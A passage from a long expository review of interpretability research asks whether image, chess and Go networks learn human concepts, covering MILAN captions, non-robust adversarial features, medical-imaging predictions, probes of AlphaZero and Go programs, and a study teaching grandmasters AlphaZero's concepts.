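log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

Here E is the set of 15 images, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would write d after seeing them, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write d about any unit. The second term gives unusual descriptions a higher score. It adds little to the score of "similar patterns", which might suit almost any set of images, and more to the score of "grass near animals".

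MILAN could name things on neither of the earlier lists, such as splashes of water. On four networks that it had not trained on, its captions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 for similarity in meaning to human descriptions. Single labels scored between 0.21 and 0.25, and logical formulas at most 0.03. The comparison favours MILAN because it had learned to write like the human describers. People do not write strings of labels joined by AND and OR, so a formula can describe a unit correctly and still score very low.

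MILAN also made mistakes that a reader could not spot from its captions alone. It described a unit that responds to animals, food and musical instruments as detecting noodle dishes. Its caption for a unit that people described as "sea life" was "similar color patterns". For a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, its caption mentioned only the dogs.

MILAN's captions were still useful. The researchers trained a network on photographs of ten kinds of object, and half of the photographs had the object's correct name written in a corner. The network learned to rely on the writing. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test photographs with random names in the corner, compared with 69.9% on photographs without misleading names. MILAN's captions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Removing 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9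 percentage points. The researchers used the misleading photographs to choose those 13, and the gain was 3.1 points when they chose units without them.

Another experiment suggests that lists of objects leave out some of what matters most to a network's accuracy. When researchers removed units in an order based on the units' captions, accuracy fell fastest if they began with units whose captions had many adjectives or prepositions, such as "the area on top of the line". Removing units whose captions had many nouns reduced accuracy less.

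*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) keeps the scoring method but lets the user write the list. It uses a model that can mark the area of a photograph that fits any given phrase. A user who suspects that a unit detects vertical rails can add "vertical rails" and run the program again. Testing a guess takes much less work because nobody has to mark the photographs by hand, but somebody still has to come up with the guess. The formulas fitted about as well as those based on human markings. For the strongest activations, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's markings and 0.070 with human ones.

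*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) presents a method for explaining single decisions, such as why a classifier called a picture a cat. The method finds the units that contributed most to the decision and generates an image that activates them strongly. It then uses another program, CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, to find the phrase closest to that image. For one picture of a cat, an earlier method produced "cushions", because cushions filled much of the photograph, while the new one produced "whisker spots".

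The phrase comes from a list of about 130 candidates. A language model writes 100 of them from the class name, and a model that can see the picture writes the other 30. Both propose things that people associate with cats. If a classifier relied on something else, the method would still return the closest of the 130 phrases, and the explanation would look just as plausible.

All these methods depend on what people notice in pictures, either directly or through models that learned from people's captions. They could therefore miss patterns that networks use but people don't notice. The 2020 study of ski resorts contained a hint that networks do use such patterns. The researchers changed a photograph of a ski resort so slightly that it looked the same, but the network now classified it as a bedroom. The detectors for snow and mountains had become less active, and those for beds and sofas more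 active. "Bed" was a good label for one of those units on ordinary photographs, but something in the altered picture activated it even though no bed was visible.

### Patterns that predict the label and that people do not see

Researchers call such an altered picture an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the small changes exploit real patterns in the data, which help to predict the right answer but mean nothing to people. Training that rewards only accuracy does not favor ears and tails over other patterns that work equally well. Before the paper appeared, many researchers had for years regarded adversarial examples as glitches.

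In their terminology a "feature" is any property of the picture that one can measure as a number, and not a direction found by a sparse autoencoder. They scale each feature f so that its average over all pictures is 0 and its variance is 1. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after an opponent has made the most damaging small change δ to each picture:

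average of the lowest possible y × f(x + δ) > 0

A non-robust feature is useful, but small changes to the image can destroy or reverse its agreement with the label. Suppose a measure of ear shape has an average agreement of 0.9, and an opponent can lower the agreement by at most 0.1. Its worst-case agreement is 0.8, so it is robust. A faint texture might have an average agreement of 0.2, which helps a network classify ordinary photographs. But if an opponent can lower the agreement by 0.5, its worst case is −0.3, and the texture can mislead the network on altered photographs.

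Striking evidence came from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they chose a class at random and computed a tiny change that made an ordinary network assign the photograph to that class. They then gave the altered photograph that class as its label. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", though to a person it was still obviously a dog. Nearly every picture in the new training set looked mislabelled.

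They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original photographs. The new network could have learned almost nothing from the visible animals and vehicles, because a picture of a dog was equally likely to have any of the labels. It must have learned mainly from the small changes, and what it learned also applied to unaltered photographs.

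In a second, harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "ship". A network that learned from what people can see would call every real dog a cat, but the new network still classified 43.7% of normal photographs correctly.

If an ordinary network relies partly on non-robust features, a verbal description that mentions only ears and tails will leave out some of what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that methods which make explanations look more sensible to people may hide patterns that the network relies on. They argued that researchers would have to change how they train the network to get explanations that are both readable and accurate, and showed that this is possible to some extent. When they rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by a network trained to resist small changes, an ordinary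 network trained on those pictures was much harder to fool.

### Are these patterns concepts?

Some adversarial examples are glitches. The computer scientist Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing about normal photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, since they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and that networks exploit them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that rely on such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit flaws specific to one set of weights. So a tiny change that fools a network doesn't by itself show that the network has a concept people lack.

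Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how useful the non-robust features are. They made one set of pictures with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust ones, and trained networks on each in four ways. One method was ordinary training with labels, and the other three used no labels and had the network fill in missing patches, remove noise, or recognise two altered versions of the same picture. They then measured how well a simple classifier worked from what each network had learned, as a fraction of the result with normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest fraction across the four methods was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones.

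Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. If a concept is a reusable distinction, that would make these features poor examples of concepts. However, the features were extracted from networks trained with labels, so it is not surprising that those networks used them best. Networks trained in other ways might have non-robust features of their own. Adversarial examples made for one training method rarely fooled networks trained by another, which is consistent with both explanations.

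The patterns may also be less alien than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people could describe in words what a feature is related to, although they still wouldn't see it in the altered picture.

Psychologists have tested whether people can see any of what networks respond to. In *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone showed people images that networks had misread, many of which looked like abstract patterns or static. They asked people to guess which of two labels the network had given, its actual answer or one chosen at random. In the first experiment, people picked the network's answer about three-quarters of the time. But choosing between two labels is much easier than producing one. In *What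 Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely with the images and the alternative labels.

Most of those images had visible distortions. In 2023 Veerabadran and colleagues tested much subtler ones in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*. They showed people two versions of a photograph, such as one of a vase, and asked which looked more like a cat. One version had been altered to make networks classify it as a cat, and people chose it more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Human vision apparently responds a little to some of the same patterns as networks do. The participants could not have described those patterns, though, and many would have said they were guessing.

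The philosopher Timo Freiesleben distinguishes human from non-human concepts in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, which first appeared in 2023. He concludes that networks may learn both kinds to make their predictions, and that the evidence suggests they do not store concepts in individual units. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, quote his two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a human concept. The part must be active when the input contains instances of the concept, and changing the part must change the role the concept plays in the prediction.

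The snow detector in the ski-resort network seems to meet both conditions, since it responds to snow and the network recognises ski resorts less well without it. But it is one selected unit, and Freiesleben doubts the general rule. Even in AlexNet, where single units matched words far better than random mixtures of units did, several units often shared one label and many had none.

The first condition is hard to apply to a non-human concept. To check whether a unit responds to snow, researchers collect pictures that they recognize as showing snow. They can't collect examples this way for a pattern that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues instead had a network produce the examples, then tested whether a second network could learn from them. The second network could, which showed that the patterns carry information about the label, but left open how many patterns there are and whether any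 of them corresponds to a single concept.

### Sex in the retina and race in an X-ray

Researchers found the invisible patterns in CIFAR-10, a research collection of tiny pictures, by deliberately altering the images. In medicine, networks have found information in unaltered images that doctors didn't know was there. In *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from more than 284,000 patients. The networks could predict age and blood pressure. They could also predict the patient's sex, which eye doctors had no known way to do from such photographs. The AUC for sex was 0.97, which means that if a man and a woman are picked at random, the network gives the man the higher score for "male" 97% of the time.

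The word "male" describes the network's output but not the evidence the network used. Someone who knew the patients' sex could use the word to predict the network's answers, but a doctor with only the photograph could not. Poplin and colleagues also mapped the areas that influenced the prediction. For sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and the macula, with some signal spread across the rest of the retina. They don't show which features of those areas the network used.

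Five years later, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) named some differences in *Artificial Intelligence, Explainability, and the Scientific Method*. They trained their own network to classify sex, studied maps of what influenced it, and wrote down 14 guesses about how male and female eyes might differ. Nine held up on new photographs, and five of those held up again on a further set. In male eyes, the blood vessel network was longer, with more branches and more branching points. The vessels also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

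They taught these signs to 26 ophthalmologists, who had performed no better than chance beforehand and did significantly better afterwards. The descriptions therefore passed a use test, which most descriptions of units are never given. This doesn't show that the network relies on the same five signs, because two groups of eyes can differ in ways that a classifier doesn't use. The signs are quite ordinary once someone points them out. A few sentences were enough to describe a cue that no expert had noticed, but finding those sentences required a trained network, 14 guesses and two rounds of testing.

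The X-ray case has been harder to explain. In *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On chest X-rays the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, although radiologists can't normally tell a patient's race from one. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61. The networks could still predict race when the researchers filtered out the fine detail or the coarse shapes, and no single region of the body accounted for the result.

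Networks may recognize race in chest X-rays partly from how hospitals take and process the images, rather than from patients' bodies. In *Acquisition Parameters Influence AI Recognition of Race in Chest X-rays and Mitigating These Factors Reduces Underdiagnosis Bias*, Lotter (2024) found that these settings affect what a network predicts about race. The settings can differ between groups of patients in the training data, and they are easy to describe in words. Adjusting for the differences also reduced a known bias, in which networks were more likely to miss disease in some groups of patients. But Lotter did not show that the settings explain all of the networks' accuracy.

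## Looking for players' concepts inside chess and Go networks

When a unit in an image network matches the word "snow", the match may be partly due to the people who took and labelled the pictures. DeepMind's program AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess without any human games, starting with random weights and playing against itself. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls it an ideal independent test because any human concept inside it can't have come from human data.

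Chess suits the test in other ways too. Schut and colleagues point out in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that people have built up chess knowledge over a long period, so researchers have a fair idea of what humans know. Ratings measure how well a person or a program plays, and the best programs have long been stronger than any person. But the test favours agreement, because people invented chess and the program has the same pieces, rules and goal as they do. Finding human concepts in AlphaZero would show that a network can acquire them without human examples, but not that it would do so in a field where people had set no rules.

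### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a network with a search. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search tries continuations and uses the network to evaluate them. During training, the network learns to predict the search's preferred moves and the result of each game.

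McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, studied the network without the search. They treated a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. "Bishop pair", for instance, is 1 if the player to move has both a dark-squared and a light-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. "Mobility" measures how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of the rules came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with formulas for features such as king safety and material (the value of the pieces on the board). The researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

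They randomly selected 100,000 games from an archive of human play and recorded the network's activations for positions in those games. Then they fitted a linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and did the same for versions of the network saved at different points in training. They scored probes by the fraction of variance explained for concepts with a range of values, and by accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scored 0, for yes-or-no concepts.

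A formula can calculate these concepts from the board, so the network's input already contains the information. But a linear probe can only multiply its inputs by weights and add the results. If it fails on the raw board and on an untrained network but succeeds on the trained one, training must have made the concept easier to read. McGrath and colleagues made both comparisons. They also fitted probes to random labels, and those probes scored zero everywhere.

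Probes could eventually read many human concepts from the network with high, though not perfect, accuracy. They often scored poorly at every layer until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, accuracy rose quickly across the early layers and typically levelled off by the tenth. One exception was whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move, for which accuracy kept rising through the whole network. This suggests that the later layers work out some consequences of the opponent's possible moves.

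As AlphaZero grew stronger, its network's activations at first matched Stockfish's score for threats more and more closely, then less closely. The largest errors for another concept, Stockfish's overall score, suggest how such a gap can arise. In 12 of the most extreme cases, the probe's estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured. Stockfish's formula can ignore an unfinished exchange of pieces because separate code keeps searching until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the next capture. If this explanation is right, the network's concept of who stands better differs from Stockfish's, but a sentence or two can explain the difference.

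Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, had not yet seen the other results when he studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, but he gave a similar account of its progress. The version from 16,000 steps valued pieces only crudely, while the version from 32,000 valued them soundly. By 64,000 steps AlphaZero had improved at king safety, and by 128,000 it was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed. Ordinary chess vocabulary was enough to describe these differences.

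### How much the named concepts explain

A readable concept may have little to do with how the network evaluates a position. McGrath and colleagues therefore tried to predict the network's evaluation v from the concepts alone, using

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + b)

where the c's are the concept scores, the w's are fitted weights, b is a constant, and tanh squeezes the total into the range from −1 to 1.

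They began with the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After about 128,000 training steps, the weights had come close to the values that players normally use, though no one had given AlphaZero those values. Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine, so a player who gives up a bishop and a pawn for a rook gains about a pawn.

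Next they used six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Material and space began to help predict the evaluation after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to help only after 8,000, and their weights grew substantially from about 32,000. The sixth concept, imbalance, received a small weight that soon fell back to about zero. Probes could still detect imbalance in the early layers, but not in the last layer before the outputs.

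The weights don't show how much of AlphaZero's evaluation the six concepts explain together. The formula predicts the same evaluation for any two positions with the same six scores, even if AlphaZero rates one as winning and the other as lost. The concepts could have large weights and still leave many such differences unexplained.

There is more direct evidence that the named concepts leave a lot out. Scores for most of them stopped rising, or fell, after the early layers. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the later layers were either choosing a move or computing something not on their list of concepts. They also split the activations into recurring parts without using labels, and could not explain most of the parts they found in the later layers.

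Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in another network. They probed for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). Accuracy for well-defined concepts fell from about 80–85% in the early layers to typically 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They drew a bolder conclusion, describing the later layers as increasingly alien.

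The decline alone doesn't establish that, because layers near the output have to produce a move and may keep a concept in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. High scores in the early layers are also hard to interpret without a comparison with the raw board, because those layers are close to it. Unlike AlphaZero, this network isn't self-taught. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), its makers trained it on Stockfish's evaluations.

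Lomasov and colleagues have better evidence that the network's concepts are narrower than those of players. They tested their probes on Chess960, a version of chess that starts with the back-row pieces shuffled, so memorised openings are useless but the concepts still apply. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 83.6% to 72.4% when they trained the probe on ordinary chess and tested it on Chess960. The network's play also drops from grandmaster strength to nearer amateur level in Chess960, as expected if it relied on familiar arrangements. Some of the drop in accuracy could come from the probes, which were trained only on ordinary positions.

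### Go terms in players' comments

A rule that detects a bishop pair is fairly easy to write, but many Go terms are too vague to capture with rules. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used players' comments instead. They collected about 10,000 games that volunteers had reviewed move by move for less skilled players. For each of 30 common Go terms, they trained probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would contain the term.

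They did this for two networks. One learned by imitating the moves in 228,000 games and played like a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, learned mainly by playing against itself. The scores below are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | standard local sequence of moves | 0.87 | 0.87 |
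| Fuseki | opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | repetitive capture sequence | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Influence | long-range effect of stones | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Sente | initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Aji | possibilities left in a position | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | quality of a group of stones | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Up | towards the centre of the board | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The probes did best on terms tied to a recognisable pattern or a stage of the game. They did worse on terms for the quality or potential of a position, such as "shape" and "aji", and worst on words such as "up" that also have everyday uses.

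A low score may reflect the comments more than the network. Reviewers often don't mention an eye that both players can see, and they sometimes mention things that never happened in the game. Tomlin and colleagues also wrote explicit rules for eyes, walls, cuts and ladders (chases that can run across the board). Probes for these four patterns had average AUCs of 0.96 and 0.98 in the two networks, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the 30 terms. So "eye" scored poorly in the comments even though the networks' activations contain plenty of information about eyes. Nobody has a rule for "aji", so its low score could come from noisy comments or from a network that lacks the concept.

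High scores also need careful interpretation. "Fuseki" means the opening, so a probe could do well on it just by detecting a nearly empty board. Tomlin and colleagues ran the same test on 60 ordinary words, and one, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most Go terms. They suspect such words tend to come up in particular Go situations. Overall, though, the Go terms were clearly easier to predict than the ordinary words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy.

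The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across words, although only one network had learned by copying human moves. This is some evidence against the idea that networks acquire human concepts only from human data. But words that reviewers use inconsistently will be hard to predict from any network, which would also raise the correlation.

The Go terms were easiest to read from the later layers of both networks, unlike the six chess concepts that Lomasov and colleagues studied. Human concepts therefore do not always become harder to read as a network gets closer to choosing a move.

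### Testing whether a network uses a concept

All these probes can find only the concepts that researchers ask about, so they would miss whatever led AlphaGo to play move 37. Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for concepts without using labels. Even when a probe succeeds, it doesn't show that the network uses the concept, as the case of imbalance illustrates.

Researchers can check a probe's result in several ways. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) applied two of them to a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A basic concept in Hex is the bridge, a pair of a player's pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

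They first checked whether the probes were succeeding through their own ability to learn patterns. They scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the shapes that matter in Hex. Then they trained a second probe on the network's activations for the scrambled boards and subtracted its accuracy from the first probe's. For example, if the first probe scored 95% on real boards and the second scored 90% on scrambled ones, only the 5-point difference would be evidence that the network represents the concept. The differences were large for concepts that could win the game at once and slightly smaller for those that would matter only later.

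For the second check, they set up boards on which the program would lose unless it used the concept. In the test for bridges, the opponent fills one of the two cells and the program has to fill the other. By the end of training, the program could win using every concept of this kind. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that the program might have passed by following a more general rule, such as "block a chain that is about to win". They also did not test whether failing to register a bridge on a particular board led to a mistake there.

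To test that kind of link, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the move changes. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. They used close relatives of the sparse autoencoder to split the network's calculations into features. Rather than start from a list of terms, they looked at the squares where each feature was most active and wrote down a rule for what it seemed to detect.

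Lin and colleagues measured how often each rule held when its feature was active, and how often the feature was active when the rule held. For a feature that seemed to mark enemy pieces that the player's own pawns could capture, the figures were 97% and 87%. For another that seemed to mark skewers, in which an attack on one piece exposes a more weakly defended or less valuable piece behind it, they were 72% and 12%. Lin and colleagues attribute low figures of the second kind to rules that are broader than the features. The network may divide a concept that players name with one word into several narrower ones.

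Three chess players rated the consistency of the situations in which a feature was active, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two types of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, and single units averaged 2.05. But the features with published rules are only a selection, and researchers can check a feature against a rule only if they can think of one.

Lin and colleagues then removed features one at a time and measured how the probability of each move changed. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced this error to features that gave too much weight to a pawn's defensive role. The explanation uses ordinary chess terms and is backed by evidence that the features affect the choice of move, but it covers only one position.

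In a similar experiment on Maia-3, a much smaller chess network, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* identified a component that helps suppress "aimless" knight moves. "Aimless" would be hard to turn into a formula, but chess players have a good idea of what it means.

### A distinction that Go programs miss

Strong programs can also lack a concept that people have. In Go, connected stones sometimes form a closed ring, and amateurs easily learn to recognise when such a group is in danger. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, and found that KataGo often misjudges these groups badly. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often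 until one move before it lost the ring. The opposing program was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. Several other leading Go programs had the same weakness as KataGo.

Further training did not remove the weakness. KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried more intensive training and a different type of network. The extra training protected against known examples, but new variants still worked, and the new type of network had the same weakness. People find the variants about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the programs fail to represent a feature of the game that amateurs learn easily.

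A probe might not have revealed the problem. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations for two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. A small part of one late layer responded very differently to the two positions. A probe could perhaps use that difference to tell closed rings from open ones, and a researcher might then report that KataGo has the concept. But if a concept is a reusable distinction, KataGo lacks this one, because whatever it detects in one ring doesn't reliably carry over to rings of other sizes or in other places.

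Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo fails to defend rings reliably because of self-play, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. Learning without human games made AlphaZero a clean test of whether human concepts emerge unaided, but it may also leave gaps that human opponents would have exposed. Go players can easily put the missing concept into words and explain to a novice how to defend a ring, but KataGo has not learned to defend one reliably even from large numbers of practice games.

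## Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

KataGo lacks a concept that any amateur can explain. AlphaGo's move 37 is the popular example of the reverse, a concept that a program has and people lack. AlphaGo had studied human play and played against versions of itself, and it beat Lee Sedol in four games out of five, according to U of T Magazine's *AI Learns Everything It Knows from Humans*. Move 37 came in the second game and surprised even Lee.

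AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit" (a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players had usually made such moves on the fourth line. Go players already had the words to describe the move, but they couldn't tell that it would work in this position. A single move also can't show that AlphaGo had a concept, in the sense of a distinction it could use again, because it might just have searched that one position very well. To find out, researchers would need other positions where the same idea applies, and a way to check whether people who study those positions get better at finding it.

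Schut and colleagues tried to teach four chess grandmasters concepts that AlphaZero had learned. They first reported the work in 2023 and published a revised account, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025. They extracted directions from AlphaZero's activations, found positions that illustrated each direction, and gave the grandmasters those positions as puzzles, without explaining any concept in words.

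### Finding a concept without a name for it

The probes that McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero need a rule or a set of labelled examples for each concept. Nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues instead compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chooses in a position with lines it rejects. If there is a reason for the choice, some pattern in the network's activations should be stronger along the chosen line than along a rejected one.

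They turned this idea into a calculation. Let pₜ be the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and rₜ the activation after t moves of a rejected line. They looked for the list of weights w that makes

|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|

as small as possible while satisfying

w · pₜ ≥ w · rₜ for every t

Keeping the total small pushes most weights to zero, so the direction depends on few units. This applies the requirement in the paper's definition that a concept leave out irrelevant information.

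Suppose a layer has three units. After one move, their activations are (3, 1, 2) on the preferred line and (1, 1, 2) on the rejected line. After two moves, they are (4, 0, 5) and (2, 3, 5). Suppose the preferred line must score at least 1 point higher each time, since otherwise weights of all zeros would work. The third unit has the same activation on both lines each time, and the second differs only after two moves. The first is 2 higher on the preferred line both times, so the smallest solution gives it a weight of 0.5 and gives the other two a weight of 0.

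For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally. They also compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different points, which left fewer directions that could fit by chance. To focus on what AlphaZero had learned late, they used positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. With that rating gap, the stronger version would be expected to score about 61% against the weaker one.

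The method can miss concepts. It finds only those that correspond to a direction, and it looks for one concept behind each plan although a plan may depend on several.

Once they had a direction, the researchers searched for prototypes, other positions where the same inequality holds between AlphaZero's preferred line and a rejected one. In one prototype, most players would capture with a rook and press their attack on Black's weakened king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and begins to shift its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes pressure off Black's king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

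### Discarding what was useless or familiar

Many of the directions matched concepts that players already have, or fitted only one position. To remove those that weren't useful, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished network on fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained this earlier version to imitate the finished network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

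Any lesson from a stronger player might help a weaker one, so Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less than those trained on prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought students to a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach. But the students taught with prototypes also did better on the random positions, so some of what they learned was general chess skill. The same could be true of a person who studies the prototypes.

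The researchers next had to remove concepts that are common in human chess. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and compared the ranks of the resulting sets of activations. The rank of a set is the smallest number of directions needed to build every activation in it as a weighted sum. In layer 19, which has 16,384 units, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. In layer 23, where the network chooses its move, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw positions had nearly equal ranks, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the grandmasters', so by this measure AlphaZero's games did not contain a wider variety of boards.

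Schut and colleagues describe rank informally as a proxy for the number of concepts, but it is a weak one. It counts a direction that the network barely uses the same as one it uses all the time. The activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) have rank 1, and adding (4, 0.001) raises the rank to 2, even though the new point is almost on the same line. Superposition also allows a layer to hold more concepts than its rank. And comparing two ranks doesn't show which directions each set is missing, so grandmasters' games could contain some that AlphaZero's lack. The difference of 412 in layer 19 is a reason to look there for unfamiliar concepts, as the researchers did, but it doesn't mean that AlphaZero has 412 concepts that people don't.

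They then rebuilt each concept's direction as closely as they could from some number of directions taken from the grandmasters' games, and again from the same number taken from AlphaZero's games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates after both filters.

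This "novelty score" measures what happens in games rather than what players know. If grandmasters understand an idea but avoid it as too risky, it will rarely appear in their games and could pass the filter as new.

### How much the grandmasters improved

All four participants had held a world championship title of some kind, and at least one was a reigning champion at the time. Schut and colleagues hoped that, for players this strong, AlphaZero's concepts would fall within the "zone of proximal development", the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's term for what learners can't yet do alone but can do with help.

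Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's lines of play, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Chance decided which puzzles came before the teaching and which came after. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* gives these results:

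| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 |

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. The last row is slightly inconsistent, because a gain of 6 percentage points fits 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15. With 16, the later total would be 24 of 52 (46%).

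Nearly half of the improvement came from one player, whose score started at zero and so could not fall. The other three players' combined score rose from about a third correct to about half. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of how far chance could shift an average) of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error is too small to fit their own counts of 8 rises, 3 ties and 2 falls. Scores change by whole puzzles, and even the least varied changes that match those counts and average 0.85 have a standard error of about 0.3. That puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero, which is still more than luck would usually produce, but much weaker evidence than the published figure would be.

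A larger problem is that the study describes no comparison group. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's surprising solutions, a player might look for surprising moves in general and score better without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that grandmasters already look for moves that aren't obvious, so a reminder should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is plausible, but they could have tested it by giving other grandmasters equally difficult positions from AlphaZero's games that did not share a concept. They had made a similar comparison with their student networks. Unrelated positions helped those networks less than prototypes did, but the prototypes also improved general play.

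World champions have little time and each puzzle takes a lot of time, so the researchers gave every player different concepts in order to test more of them. As a result, they could not compare how two players did on the same concept. They call the human study preliminary and its result a proof of concept.

### What the players could put into words

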